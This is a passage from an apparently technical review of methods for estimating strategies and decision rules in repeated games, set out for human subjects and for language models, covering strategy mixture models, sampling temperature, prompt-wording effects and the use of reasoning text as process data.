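Players in a repeated game see what happened in earlier rounds, so a decision rule has to give a choice after every possible history. Economists call such a rule a strategy. Most of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but cooperating can earn more over many rounds if the other player cooperates in response.

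### Strategy frequency estimation

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) introduced the standard method for estimating which strategies a group of players used. Their subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in six versions, which differed in the reward for mutual cooperation and in the probability of another round (one half or three quarters). The method starts from a list of candidate strategies, and they used six:

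- Always defect.
- Always cooperate.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects, then defects for the rest of the game.
- Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates in the first round and after any round in which both players made the same choice.
- T2 responds to a defection by defecting for two rounds, then returns to cooperation.

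For each round, the researcher works out what each strategy would prescribe given both players' actual earlier choices, including any mistakes. All subjects in one version of the game share an error rate e, which throughout this section means the rate of wrong choices. As in the cage task, the probability of a subject's whole record under a strategy is a product, with a factor of 1 − e for each choice that agrees with the strategy and e for each choice that does not. The record covers all of the subject's games, so the method assumes that each subject kept to one strategy throughout. The researcher then uses these probabilities in the usual mixture likelihood and finds the class shares and the value of e that maximize it. *stratEst* (Dvorak, 2023) reproduces Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates with the software package of the same name. In the version with the smallest reward and the shorter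 games, the error rate was 6 percent.

### The partner's play decides what can be learned

Against a partner who never defects, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all cooperate in every round. Any such record has the same probability under all three strategies, so the data cannot determine their shares. After a single defection by the partner, the strategies' moves differ. In the table, the partner defects in round 3 of a ten-round game and cooperates otherwise (C is cooperate, D is defect).

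| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D |

Suppose the error rate is 5 percent and a subject's moves match the tit-for-tat row exactly. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger disagree on six of the ten moves, so the record is 19^6, or about 47 million, times as probable under tit-for-tat as under grim trigger. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate disagree only in round 4, so the record is only 19 times as probable under tit-for-tat as under always-cooperate. A single defection by the opponent is therefore enough to determine whether the subject forgives, but it leaves some doubt about whether the subject retaliates.

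In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) acknowledge that their estimates do not cleanly separate unconditional from conditional cooperation. In their experiment, 234 people played either GPT-5.2 or another person. When players could chat before every round, participants' most common estimated strategy was tit-for-tat against a person (40 percent) but always-cooperate against GPT-5.2 (40 percent, compared with 15 percent against a person). People may have been more forgiving toward the model, but GPT-5.2 also opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, so participants who would have retaliated seldom had reason to.

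GPT-5.2's own play fit tit-for-tat best in every condition. This estimate is probably most reliable in the condition without chat, where people cooperated in only 49 percent of rounds and so gave the model many defections to respond to. Strategies are much harder to tell apart when two copies of a cooperative model play each other, because always-cooperate and tit-for-tat differ only after a defection. In a 2023 experiment that Anwar and Georgalos describe, two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates, and researchers classified their strategies as mostly cooperative ones such as these two.

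Simulation can expose such problems before an experiment. The researcher generates choices from known strategies, played against the kind of opponents planned for the experiment, and checks whether the estimator recovers each strategy's true share. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) did this with 32 simulated players of four types. In one version of its game, with little noise, the average estimates were all within half a percentage point of the true shares.

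### Random opponents and three early models

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1, so most games contained many defections. They ran 100 games of 100 rounds at each setting, with a temperature of 0.7, and showed the model only the last ten rounds. When the prompt included the full history, Llama 2 had drifted back to full cooperation against an opponent that always defected.

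Grim trigger fit Llama 3 best against every type of opponent. It also fit Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 best against hostile opponents, but always-cooperate fit them better once the opponent's probability of cooperating passed 0.6. This change suggests that the candidates did not include the rule these two models used, because a single strategy should describe a model's play against every opponent. For example, a model that cooperated whenever the opponent had cooperated in at least seven of the last ten rounds would look roughly like grim trigger against a hostile opponent and like always-cooperate against a friendly one. Llama 2's cooperation rate rose most steeply when the opponent's probability of cooperating was between 0.6 and 0.7, as a threshold rule like this would produce.

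Grim trigger is also a weaker description of GPT-3.5's play than the label suggests. Against an opponent that defects half the time, grim trigger cooperates for two rounds on average and defects for the other 98, so only about two moves per game distinguish it from always-defect. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds against opponents that cooperated less than half the time, so at least about 18 of its 100 moves per game must have contradicted grim trigger, the strategy that fit it best.

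Fontana and colleagues estimated a score between 0 and 1 for each strategy in each game, then averaged the scores over games. They state that the scores need not add up to one. If each game were assigned to a single strategy, the proportions would have to add up to one, so these scores measure how closely the play resembled each strategy rather than the proportion of games that followed it. The main text gives no error rate that would show how loose the resemblance was.

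### Asking for each move separately

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) wrote the game histories into the prompt, so they did not have to wait for informative ones to arise. They described the game neutrally, calling the options L and R, and told the model what both players had chosen in the previous round. They asked each model for its choice 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes, and 50 times for its opening move. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50 for four of the models. "Exploited" means that one player cooperated while the other defected.

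| Model | Opening move | Both cooperated | Model was exploited | Model exploited the other | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger exactly. Claude's match Forgiver, which defects only after being exploited, and Llama's resemble a generous version of tit-for-tat. Pal and colleagues describe Gemini's as a variation on win-stay-lose-shift. However, that strategy always cooperates after mutual defection, and Gemini did so only 42 percent of the time, which is slightly closer to grim trigger's rate of zero. GPT-5 fell between win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver. These strategies differ only after the player has exploited the other player, and in that case GPT-5 cooperated in 27 of 50 calls.

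This method has no error term and no classes. It treats each proportion as part of the model's strategy, so an occasional slip counts as deliberate randomization. The proportions are also estimates, so zero cooperative answers in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent, which would matter in a game of 100 rounds.

Measuring a response to every outcome lets researchers calculate how a strategy would do against opponents it has never played against. In an endless game, all five strategies were Nash equilibria, meaning that no opponent could do better against the strategy than a copy of it would. When the game had a 1 percent chance of ending after each round, only the GPT-4o and Llama strategies were Nash equilibria.

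The estimated strategies depended on how much of the game the prompt described. The original prompt said only that the interaction would last "several rounds." When Pal and colleagues stated a probability of ending after each round, Llama switched to grim trigger at all four probabilities they tried, from 1 to 50 percent, while Claude kept to Forgiver. When the prompt described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude defected after mutual cooperation if it had been exploited in the round before that, which a strategy estimated from one-round histories could not have shown.

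Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for at least ten rounds, and every model cooperated in every round. Someone who saw only these games could not have told any of the five strategies apart. When the prompt said the game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 behaved differently, defecting in the last round of each of its games.

### Ten thousand games with different stakes and languages

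*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses exact matching and a trained classifier instead of the mixture likelihood. Pairs of agents running the same model played ten-round games, framed in the prompt as a criminal interrogation with prison-style penalties to minimize. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran the games in five languages. They also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. The full design had 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

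Multiplying every penalty by the same number changed the behavior of all five models, although standard theory predicts no change because the incentives stay the same. The table shows the lowest and highest average cooperation across the ten factors, followed by two measures of how well the play matched four strategies: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift.

| Model | Cooperation | Games that exactly one strategy fits (factor up to 0.1 / 0.25 and above) | Rounds that contradict the nearest strategy (factor 0.01 / 1,000) |
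|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | 18% / 4% | 1.7 / 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | 10% / 8% | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | 32% / 16% | 0.5 / 1.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49% | 72% / 54% | 0.3 / 1.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | 45% / 17% | 0.9 / 0.4 |

Language also changed these effects. For every model, the difference between the highest and lowest cooperation rates was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and four of the five models were most sensitive to the stakes in English. The prompts are not exact translations, because the Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties but included an instruction to maximize reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five versions as different prompts.

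Exact matching allows no errors. If the moves fit several strategies equally well, or fit none, a neural network picks the label. The researchers trained it on simulated games between players who followed the four strategies with some noise. It identified the right strategy in 98.5 percent of simulated games like those it had trained on, and in 93.6 percent of games with a kind of noise absent from its training. These figures apply only to players who use one of the four strategies. The network always assigns one of the four labels, even when none is right, and 95 percent of the tit-for-tat labels went to games that no strategy fit exactly. Han and colleagues therefore describe the labels as resemblances, and say that stronger claims would need longer games and mixture-based estimators.

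Random play provides a baseline for the last column of the table. If both players tossed a coin in every round, their moves would contradict the nearest of the four strategies in only about 3.3 rounds out of ten, because the nearest is picked from four. Compared with that baseline, the figures of about 2 for Claude and GPT show only a modest resemblance to any of the strategies.

The identification problem also affects Grok's results. Its play was closer to the four strategies at the largest stakes than at the smallest, yet far fewer of its games fit exactly one strategy once the factor rose above 0.1. The likely reason is that Grok cooperated more at higher stakes. A game of unbroken mutual cooperation fits always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift equally well. Because the moves in every such game are the same, the network gives them all the same label, and its training determines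 which one.

In all five models, an agent's own previous move predicted its next move better than its partner's previous move did. The models might tend to repeat their own moves, which none of the four strategies includes, but the pattern could also come from pooling different kinds of players. Suppose half the agents cooperate in 90 percent of rounds and the other half in 10 percent, regardless of what happened before. In the pooled data, agents cooperate 82 percent of the time after cooperating themselves and 18 percent of the time after defecting. The personas could easily have created such groups, since Qwen cooperated 68 to 91 percentage points *more* when the prompt called it selfish.

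### Do people randomize?

Experimental economists disagree about similar patterns in people. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) describes two analyses of the same group of Dal Bó and Fréchette's subjects. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) assumed that everyone used a pure strategy, which prescribes a definite move after every history, and estimated that 55 percent played tit-for-tat. Breitmoser (2015) allowed strategies that randomize and estimated that 90 percent played one called semi-grim. A semi-grim player cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection, and cooperates with a fixed probability if only one player defected, regardless of which one.

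On the first account, people follow different fixed strategies and depart from them only by error. On the second, most people share one strategy, semi-grim, and randomize within it. If errors occur at a common rate, they should be as frequent after mutual cooperation as after any other outcome, whereas semi-grim players randomize only after one player has exploited the other. Subjects who follow a pure strategy such as tit-for-tat should also respond in much the same way each time they are exploited, while the responses of semi-grim players should vary.

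Romero and Rosokha asked people for their strategies directly. After some practice, 124 subjects each set five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round, and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The computer then played their games using these probabilities, so the subjects had a financial reason to specify the strategy they wanted. Each probability could be any whole percentage from 0 to 100, which allowed more than 10 billion strategies.

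About 67 percent of the subjects chose a strategy with some randomization, but none chose semi-grim. Even when Romero and Rosokha allowed deviations of up to 25 percentage points from semi-grim, only 10 subjects matched it. The most common kind of mixed strategy was a softened tit-for-tat, which was more likely to cooperate after exploiting the partner than after being exploited. Another 37 subjects specified tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always-defect exactly. Subjects who revised their strategies midway usually made them less random.

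Because the researchers knew every subject's strategy, they could check the strategies estimated from the moves alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette's method, with a list of 20 pure strategies, correctly identified tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect as the most common, although it classified many of the softened tit-for-tat players as tit-for-tat. With Breitmoser's list, semi-grim was estimated to be the most common strategy, at 35 percent, although nobody had chosen it.

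Semi-grim did well in the estimation because it is flexible where there are few observations. About 80 percent of the moves came after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, where semi-grim prescribes the same moves as grim trigger. Its free probability could then be fitted to the moves after the rarer outcomes. This version of the estimator also ignored the first round, so it could not separate players who opened with cooperation from those who opened with defection. When Romero and Rosokha dropped two little-used strategies from the list, one of the remaining strategies described an almost entirely different set of subjects.

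The experiment may overstate how much people want to randomize, because 99 of the 101 settings for each probability were random. Romero and Rosokha ran further sessions that made definite moves easier to select and let strategies depend on up to eight earlier rounds. The share of subjects who randomized fell to between 53 and 55 percent, which was not a statistically significant decline, but the randomness in the actual moves fell by about half. One subject's strategy defected unless the partner had cooperated twice in a row. It involved no chance, but a researcher who looked only at the previous round would have seen it cooperate about 31 percent of the time after exploiting the partner.

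### When every move is a random draw

A language model that answers with a single token has some probability of cooperating after any transcript, so strictly speaking it always plays a mixed strategy. It is still useful to check whether those probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and whether an early sampled answer determines the later ones.

A model might follow tit-for-tat in half of its games and grim trigger in the other half. Against the partner who defects only in round 3, it would then defect in every round from 5 to 10 in half of its games. Another model might always follow tit-for-tat, except that it tosses a coin to choose its move whenever it has just exploited the partner. This model also cooperates in round 5 half the time, but it defects in every round from 5 to 10 in only 1.6 percent of games, because all six tosses must select defection. Full games can therefore distinguish a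 mixture of strategies from a randomizing strategy that looks back one round.

Sampled games cannot distinguish a mixture of pure strategies from a single randomizing strategy if the randomizing strategy may use the whole transcript. A model could toss a coin to choose its move in round 5, then copy that move from the transcript in later rounds. This would produce exactly the same games, in the same proportions, as the mixture of tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for players who remember their own moves, any mixture of pure strategies has an equivalent strategy that randomizes move by move.

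Researchers studying people can observe several games per person to test whether each person has a stable strategy. A person who plays tit-for-tat in one game will often play it in the next, and a strategy that starts fresh in each game would not produce that correlation. Separate games with a language model share no memory, so under a fixed prompt they are not correlated. The estimated share for each strategy is then a proportion of games, and "half the games follow grim trigger" is another way to describe the model's move-by-move probabilities.

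With a language model, unlike with a person, a researcher can stop a game at any point and sample the next move many times from the identical transcript. If the model cooperates in 40 percent of the games in which it has just been exploited, but always gives the same answer to any one transcript, it is following a definite rule that depends on more than the last round. There are signs that such consistency could be common in models that reason before answering. When Foster made one player's prize larger in matching pennies, for 65 of 72 versions of the prompt Gemma 4 with reasoning on gave the same answer in all 40 replies.

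GPT-5 cooperated in 27 of 50 answers to the same prompt, so differences in history can't explain why its answers varied. It might have used Forgiver in some calls and win-stay-lose-shift in others, or randomized in all of them. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher would need a longer game in which the model exploits its partner at least twice, and could then compare how it responds each time, as Birnbaum did with repeated questions.

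## How temperature and prompt wording change the estimates

The class shares and error rates reported so far mostly come from one temperature and one wording of the prompt. Temperature can change the class shares as well as the amount of noise, and a change of wording can produce classes that have nothing to do with decision rules. (Error rates in this section count wrong answers.)

### Answers of a single token

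If the whole reply is one token, a short calculation gives the effect of temperature. The network gives the tokens A and B the scores u_A and u_B. At temperature T, the probability of each token is proportional to exp(u/T), so

log[P(A)/P(B)] = (u_A − u_B)/T.

The left side is the log-odds of A. Suppose a model answers the cage question with A in 70 percent of calls at T = 1, so the odds are 7 to 3 and the log-odds are 0.85. Halving T to 0.5 doubles the log-odds to 1.69, and the model answers A 84 percent of the time. At T = 0.25 it answers A 97 percent of the time, and at T = 2 only 60 percent.

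Halving T therefore has the same effect as halving s, the noise parameter in the logit formula for the cage task. A subject who errs on 30 percent of close problems and 2 percent of easy ones would err on about 16 percent and 0.04 percent at half the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that drawing a token at temperature T gives exactly the same probabilities as adding a random shock, scaled by T, to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. Economists have long modeled noisy human choices this way.

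Varying the temperature reveals nothing new about the rule behind a one-token answer, because it multiplies every item's log-odds by the same factor and so leaves the rule's relative weights unchanged. If a model weighted the sample at 2.38 and the starting odds at 1.86, halving the temperature would double both weights. A mixture model that treated each temperature as a subject, as *Who is More Bayesian* did, could therefore find only classes that differ in noise.

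This may explain a result in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which estimates how much more a model would pay for a feature it prefers. That amount is a ratio of two weights. The estimates at temperature zero were generally representative of those from ten runs at 0.7, although the spread between runs depended heavily on the model.

In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a model used the color of a ball to infer which of two boxes the ball came from, in 400 scenarios at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The fitted logit curve became flatter as the temperature rose. The formula predicts this flattening, but so would almost any account of temperature. The formula also predicts, more specifically, that the slope at 0.5 is twice the slope at 1.

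Temperature has little visible effect when the gap between the scores is large. Foster switched off Gemma 4's reasoning and told it to choose one letter with a stated probability. It picked the likelier letter in all 23,040 replies where the stated probabilities were unequal, at every temperature he retained.

### Reasoning that settles on a rule early

A model that reasons before answering makes many draws, and temperature affects all of them. Suppose one early draw determines which rule the model uses, with a 70 percent chance of resemblance and a 30 percent chance of Bayes' rule at T = 1. A later draw produces a slip 10 percent of the time. The table shows what happens on the cage question, where resemblance gives A and Bayes' rule gives B. The last column is for a one-token answer whose probabilities match the mixture's at T = 1.

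| Temperature | Calls that use resemblance | Error rate | Answers of A, mixture | Answers of A, one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 25% | 55% | 58% |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 66% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 1.2% | 84% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 97% | below 0.1% | 97% | 93% |

Only one rule remains near temperature zero, so finding a single rule there doesn't show that the model uses only one at its normal temperature. The size of temperature's effect on the estimates depends on how close the rules' probabilities are in the early draw. Kader and Lee's estimated levels, for example, hardly changed between temperatures of 0.25 and 0.75.

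The rule a model uses at temperature zero may not be the one it uses most often at T = 1. Suppose that three different openings, each with a 23.3 percent probability, lead to resemblance, and one opening with a 30 percent probability leads to Bayes' rule. Resemblance has a 70 percent share at T = 1, 64 percent at T = 0.5, and 52 percent at T = 0.25. At zero, the model always takes the most likely opening, so it uses Bayes' rule in every call.

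With the shared-opening design described earlier, a researcher can reduce errors without changing the share of answers that use each rule. The researcher samples the openings at the normal temperature and the continuations at a lower one. In the table's example, sampling the continuations at 0.5 would cut the error rate to about 1 percent, while 70 percent of the openings would still use resemblance.

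### The scaling test

To test whether all the randomness in an answer comes from a single draw, the researcher can estimate each item's log-odds at several temperatures and multiply each estimate by T. If it does, the product is the same at every temperature. In the table's mixture, the product for an item on which the rules disagree rises from 0.66 at T = 1 to 0.82 at T = 0.5. For an item on which they agree, it stays at 2.20, because only the slips affect the odds there. A product that changes on items where the rules disagree, but not on items where they agree, is some evidence of a mixture.

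The test needs more than 2,000 answers at each temperature to distinguish the mixture from the one-token model reliably. At T = 0.5, the mixture predicts 84 percent and the one-token model predicts 79 percent, but the 79 percent figure depends on an estimate at T = 1.

A constant product doesn't show that the model uses only one rule, because a mixture of rules can produce one too. If the model always applies the selected rule correctly, its answer depends only on the draw that selects the rule, so the log-odds still scale exactly as 1/T. A single rule can also fail the test, because the log-odds would not scale exactly as 1/T if the model had several chances to make an arithmetic mistake.

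Truncated sampling can break the scaling even for a one-token answer. Many services use "top-p" sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the software applies the temperature first. At T = 1, A has 70 percent, which is below the threshold, so B stays available and the split is 70/30. At T = 0.5, A has 84 percent, so the software discards B and the model answers A every time. Foster switched truncation off, while *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) crosses temperature with 16 sampling specifications, for 144 combinations in all, which would allow researchers to separate the effects of temperature and truncation.

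Pooling different prompts also hides the scaling. In one version of matching pennies with a large prize for choosing Top, Gemma 4 without reasoning chose Top in 92 percent of replies across 12 wordings. From that pooled figure, the formula predicts 99 percent at T = 0.5. But the rate was 100 percent for ten wordings, 90 percent for one and 17.5 percent for another. Applied to each wording separately, the formula leaves the ten at 100 percent, raises the 90 to 99 and lowers the 17.5 to 4, so the pooled figure would stay at about 92 percent.

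In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), replies became erratic and nonsensical above a temperature of 1.8. Foster stopped raising a model's temperature once fewer than 95 percent of its replies were valid.

The test is impossible for many commercial models because some current models accept only one temperature and others ignore the setting. Foster could set the temperature to 1 only where the provider accepted a temperature setting, and the providers did not disclose all their sampling settings. If a service also hides token probabilities, the researcher has only answers sampled by an unknown procedure. Models with downloadable weights avoid these problems.

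### Five settings varied together

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5, a family of downloadable models, under 360 combinations of temperature and four other factors. The study used five temperatures (0.2 to 1.3), six model sizes (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), and two levels of quantization, which stores the network's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The models were either base models, which only continue text, or instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. The framing of the game was neutral, cooperative or competitive.

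Teo used the beauty contest with a target of two-thirds of the average and a ten-round public goods game. In the latter, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a selfish player contributes nothing, although the group earns most if everyone contributes everything. Teo tested six hypotheses:

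1. Larger models reason more deeply.
2. A model keeps the same level throughout a repeated game.
3. It responds to the type of game but not to the current round.
4. Instruction tuning changes where it starts.
5. Temperature widens the spread around one level but cannot create several levels.
6. Quantization has no systematic effect.

In the public goods game, instruction-tuned models contributed more in the first round than base models, and quantization made no measurable difference. Framing had no effect on average, but competitive framing lowered the first contributions of larger models relative to smaller ones. The spread of first-round contributions grew with model size and temperature. Together, the five settings explained only 15 percent of the differences in spread.

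The evidence for the fifth hypothesis is weak. Teo's regression measures how widely the answers spread, so it cannot show whether the extra variation is scatter around one level or comes from a second level. At a temperature of 0.7, the guesses Teo plots cluster at "one or two points," depending on the model. Raising the temperature can also make a second level more frequent. If a single draw gives the level-1 guess of 33 with a probability of 90 percent and the level-2 guess of 22 with 10 percent, doubling the temperature changes the split to 75/25. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* reports that higher temperatures helped a model approximate the several peaks in human answers. Temperature also affected how contributions changed over the rounds about as strongly as instruction tuning did, so it did more than add noise.

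Reasoning depth varied irregularly with model size in the beauty contest. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. Teo treats this as an exception, but 44.44 is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have reasoned down from the top of the range instead of from the midpoint. Without that model and one other irregular size, the other four were in the predicted order at three of the five temperatures. The reported p-value of 0.042 is one in 24, the lowest possible for an ordering of four items.

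The second and third hypotheses did better. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the comparison data, but the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. The largest instruction-tuned model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another than when the game had a fixed length. Yet at four of the five temperatures, it did not give less when the prompt announced the final round. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a contribution level associated with the type of game and do not work backward from the end. This may not apply to newer models, since GPT-5 defected in the last round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games.

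No combination of settings reproduced the human distribution. Pooling different settings came closer, raising the relative spread from 0.109 for a single combination to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Fitting a mixture model to such a pool might yield several levels of reasoning, but these would correspond to the model sizes and settings the researcher chose.

### New payoffs and new names for familiar games

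A rule that depends on payoffs should give the same choices when the actions are renamed, and often different choices when the payoffs change. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested both changes in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used a 16-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earned each player 4 points, mutual defection earned each 2, and a lone defector earned 6 while the other player earned 1.

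One variant kept these payoffs but renamed the actions after those in the Stag Hunt, a game about coordination. Another kept the original names but used Stag Hunt payoffs. Mutual cooperation then earned 6 each and defecting against a cooperator earned 4, so the best reply to cooperation was to cooperate. A third variant changed both names and payoffs. Eight model versions, including three generations of Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3, played against copies of themselves and against simple algorithms. Each model played with three prompts, choosing each move either from a single reply or by majority vote among several. Each pairing played five games with single replies and two with voting.

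The paper appears to have swapped its results for the first and third variants. The table for the first variant, the renamed game, shows models averaging 96 points against their own copies. Both copies would have to earn 6 points every round to average that, which the original payoffs do not allow. In the table for the third variant, perfect cooperation earns 64 points, or 4 per round.

If the tables are swapped, new names made no difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3, which still cooperated fully with their copies. When Mistral Large chose its moves from single replies, its average scores against copies of itself fell from 60–64 points to 39–60, so its play depended on the names. The paper also concludes that renaming kept models from recognizing simple opponents until near the end of the game, but this seems to rest on the swapped results.

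Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 scored 96 under Stag Hunt payoffs, and both also cooperated in every round against their copies under the original payoffs. A rule of cooperating with any cooperative partner would explain both results, so the scores of 96 do not establish that these two models recalculated the incentives, although Georgousis and colleagues interpret such scores as evidence that models did.

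Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on, using the basic prompt and single replies, scored 32 against its copy in every prisoner's dilemma, which is the score for constant mutual defection. Under Stag Hunt payoffs it averaged 68, with a standard deviation of 33 across five games, so some games probably ended near 96 and others near 32. The payoffs affected its play, but not in every game. Against an algorithm that alternated between the two moves, it averaged 48 to 50 with single replies, depending on the prompt. Constant defection would have scored 48, and constant cooperation 56. This suggests that it mostly kept defecting even though cooperation would have scored higher.

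The study also tripled the stakes when rock meets paper in rock-paper-scissors, and most models kept playing the three moves about equally often. Georgousis and colleagues would have counted a shift toward the higher-reward moves as adaptation. But in equilibrium, players choose scissors 60 percent of the time and the other two moves 20 percent each, because scissors is the only move that avoids the high-stakes pairing. A model that shifted toward rock or paper would therefore have moved away from equilibrium.

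### Classes that reflect wording

If a researcher treats each version of a prompt as a simulated subject, wording alone can produce perfectly separated classes. With a moderate prize for Top in Foster's experiment, Gemma 4 without reasoning chose Top in all 40 replies to each of the six prompts that listed Top first, and never chose it in the six that listed it second. Fitting a mixture model to these 480 replies would produce two equal classes with no errors, "always Top" and "always Bottom," which match the two listing orders exactly.

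Option labels can also change a model's answers. When answering without reasoning, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an option 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Foster tested whether the choice probability was the same across all 12 wordings in each of 36 combinations of model, prize and role, and rejected this in 35.

The order of the options tends to matter most when a model favors them about equally. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measured a model's support for each option separately and found that the order mostly affected which of its highest-ranked options it chose. Buchanan and Foster found that models ranked investments fairly consistently but that the strength of their preferences changed with the presentation, so their choices reversed only when they were nearly indifferent.

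This is a serious problem for estimating decision rules, because the items that separate two rules are often close. Bayes' rule and resemblance, for example, disagree on only two cage problems, both close. A model that picks the first-listed cage whenever a problem is close would answer A to both if the prompt lists A first (rule 3-3-2 in El-Gamal and Grether's notation) and B to both if it lists B first (rule 4-3-3). A researcher who used only the problem with four Ns would mistake the first rule for resemblance and the second for Bayes' rule.

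Personas create classes in the same way, as Nakajima's cooperative and uncooperative ones did. Translations can too, given how much the effect of the stakes varied by language in Han and colleagues' repeated games.

#### Recent measurements

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews studies in which trivial changes, such as new option labels, altered a model's answers more than 70 percent of the time. More recent measurements vary widely.

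- *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, reversed the options on an agree–disagree scale and found an average change of only 0.03 points across models.
- In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), models chose how to divide payoffs between themselves and others. Reversing the nine options made Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano less generous on average, but shifted GPT-5.4 in the opposite direction.
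- *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, and 83 percent of the pairs of item and model gave the same answer in all 33 draws. GPT-5-mini was an exception. It favored the first-listed option by 16 points when asked to restate its view, and the last-listed by 23 points in a yes/no format.
- *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested whether earlier text in the prompt made models more cautious. Moving the instruction to give only an answer into a higher-priority message reduced the effect of negative text by 7.5 points, and Gemma's response reversed direction between some formats.

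The small average order effect in *AuAu* doesn't rule out larger effects in individual models, since shifts in opposite directions cancel. Researchers therefore need to measure order effects for their own model and question format instead of using a correction from another study.

### Separating rules from wording

The first remedy is to randomize the wording from item to item within each simulated subject. If one subject always sees A first and another always sees B first, a preference for the first option affects each subject's answers consistently across items, as a rule would. When the order is randomized for each item, this preference still raises the error rate but no longer adds correlation among a subject's answers. It also helps to choose items so that each rule prescribes each letter and each list position equally often.

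Averaging the choice percentages from the two orders can still distort the estimates. Suppose that A's real advantage alone gives log-odds of 0.4, or a 60 percent chance of being chosen, and that being listed first adds 1.5 to the log-odds while being listed second subtracts 1.5. The model then chooses A in 87 percent of calls when A comes first and 25 percent when it comes second, an average of 56 percent. At half the temperature, the average falls to 54 percent, although the real advantage alone would now give 69 percent. Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages gives the correct answer at both temperatures. Buchanan and Foster's regressions remove a position effect in a similar way, with a constant term for the first-listed option.

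The second remedy is to enter wording as a covariate of class membership. Instead of a single class share λ, the researcher estimates

log[λ/(1 − λ)] = a + bw,

where w is 1 for one wording and 0 for the other. A large b means that the wording largely determines which class a subject falls into. The model should also allow wording to affect the answers directly within a class, or it may treat a simple position bias as a change of rule. Foster's regressions give every prompt version its own baseline for this reason. They also treat the 12 versions, not the hundreds of replies, as the independent units when calculating uncertainty. Sampling one prompt thousands of times says nothing about how the results would vary under other prompts.

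The third remedy is to test whether the classes recur under new wordings, as in the earlier check on held-out items but with some of the prompts held out instead. The shares may change, since wording can influence which rule a model uses. But if a class represents a payoff-based rule, its choices should stay the same when the actions are renamed and change as the rule prescribes when the payoffs change. With 12 versions like Foster's, a researcher could estimate the classes on eight and test them on the other four.

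## Reasoning text as evidence of the rule in use

An answer of B on the cage question could come from Bayes' rule or from a slip under resemblance. A model that reasons before answering also produces text that may show which of the two happened. Such a record of how a subject reached a choice is called process data, and economists were adding it to mixture models long before language models existed. (Error rates in this section count wrong answers and wrong labels, not random guesses.)

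### A second indicator from each call

Suppose a grader reads each reasoning text, without the final answer, and labels it "resemblance" or "Bayes' rule." The label is a second indicator of the call's class, so it adds one factor to each class's term in the likelihood. With resemblance as class 1 and Bayes' rule as class 2, a call contributes

λ_1 P_1(answer) Q_1(label) + λ_2 P_2(answer) Q_2(label),

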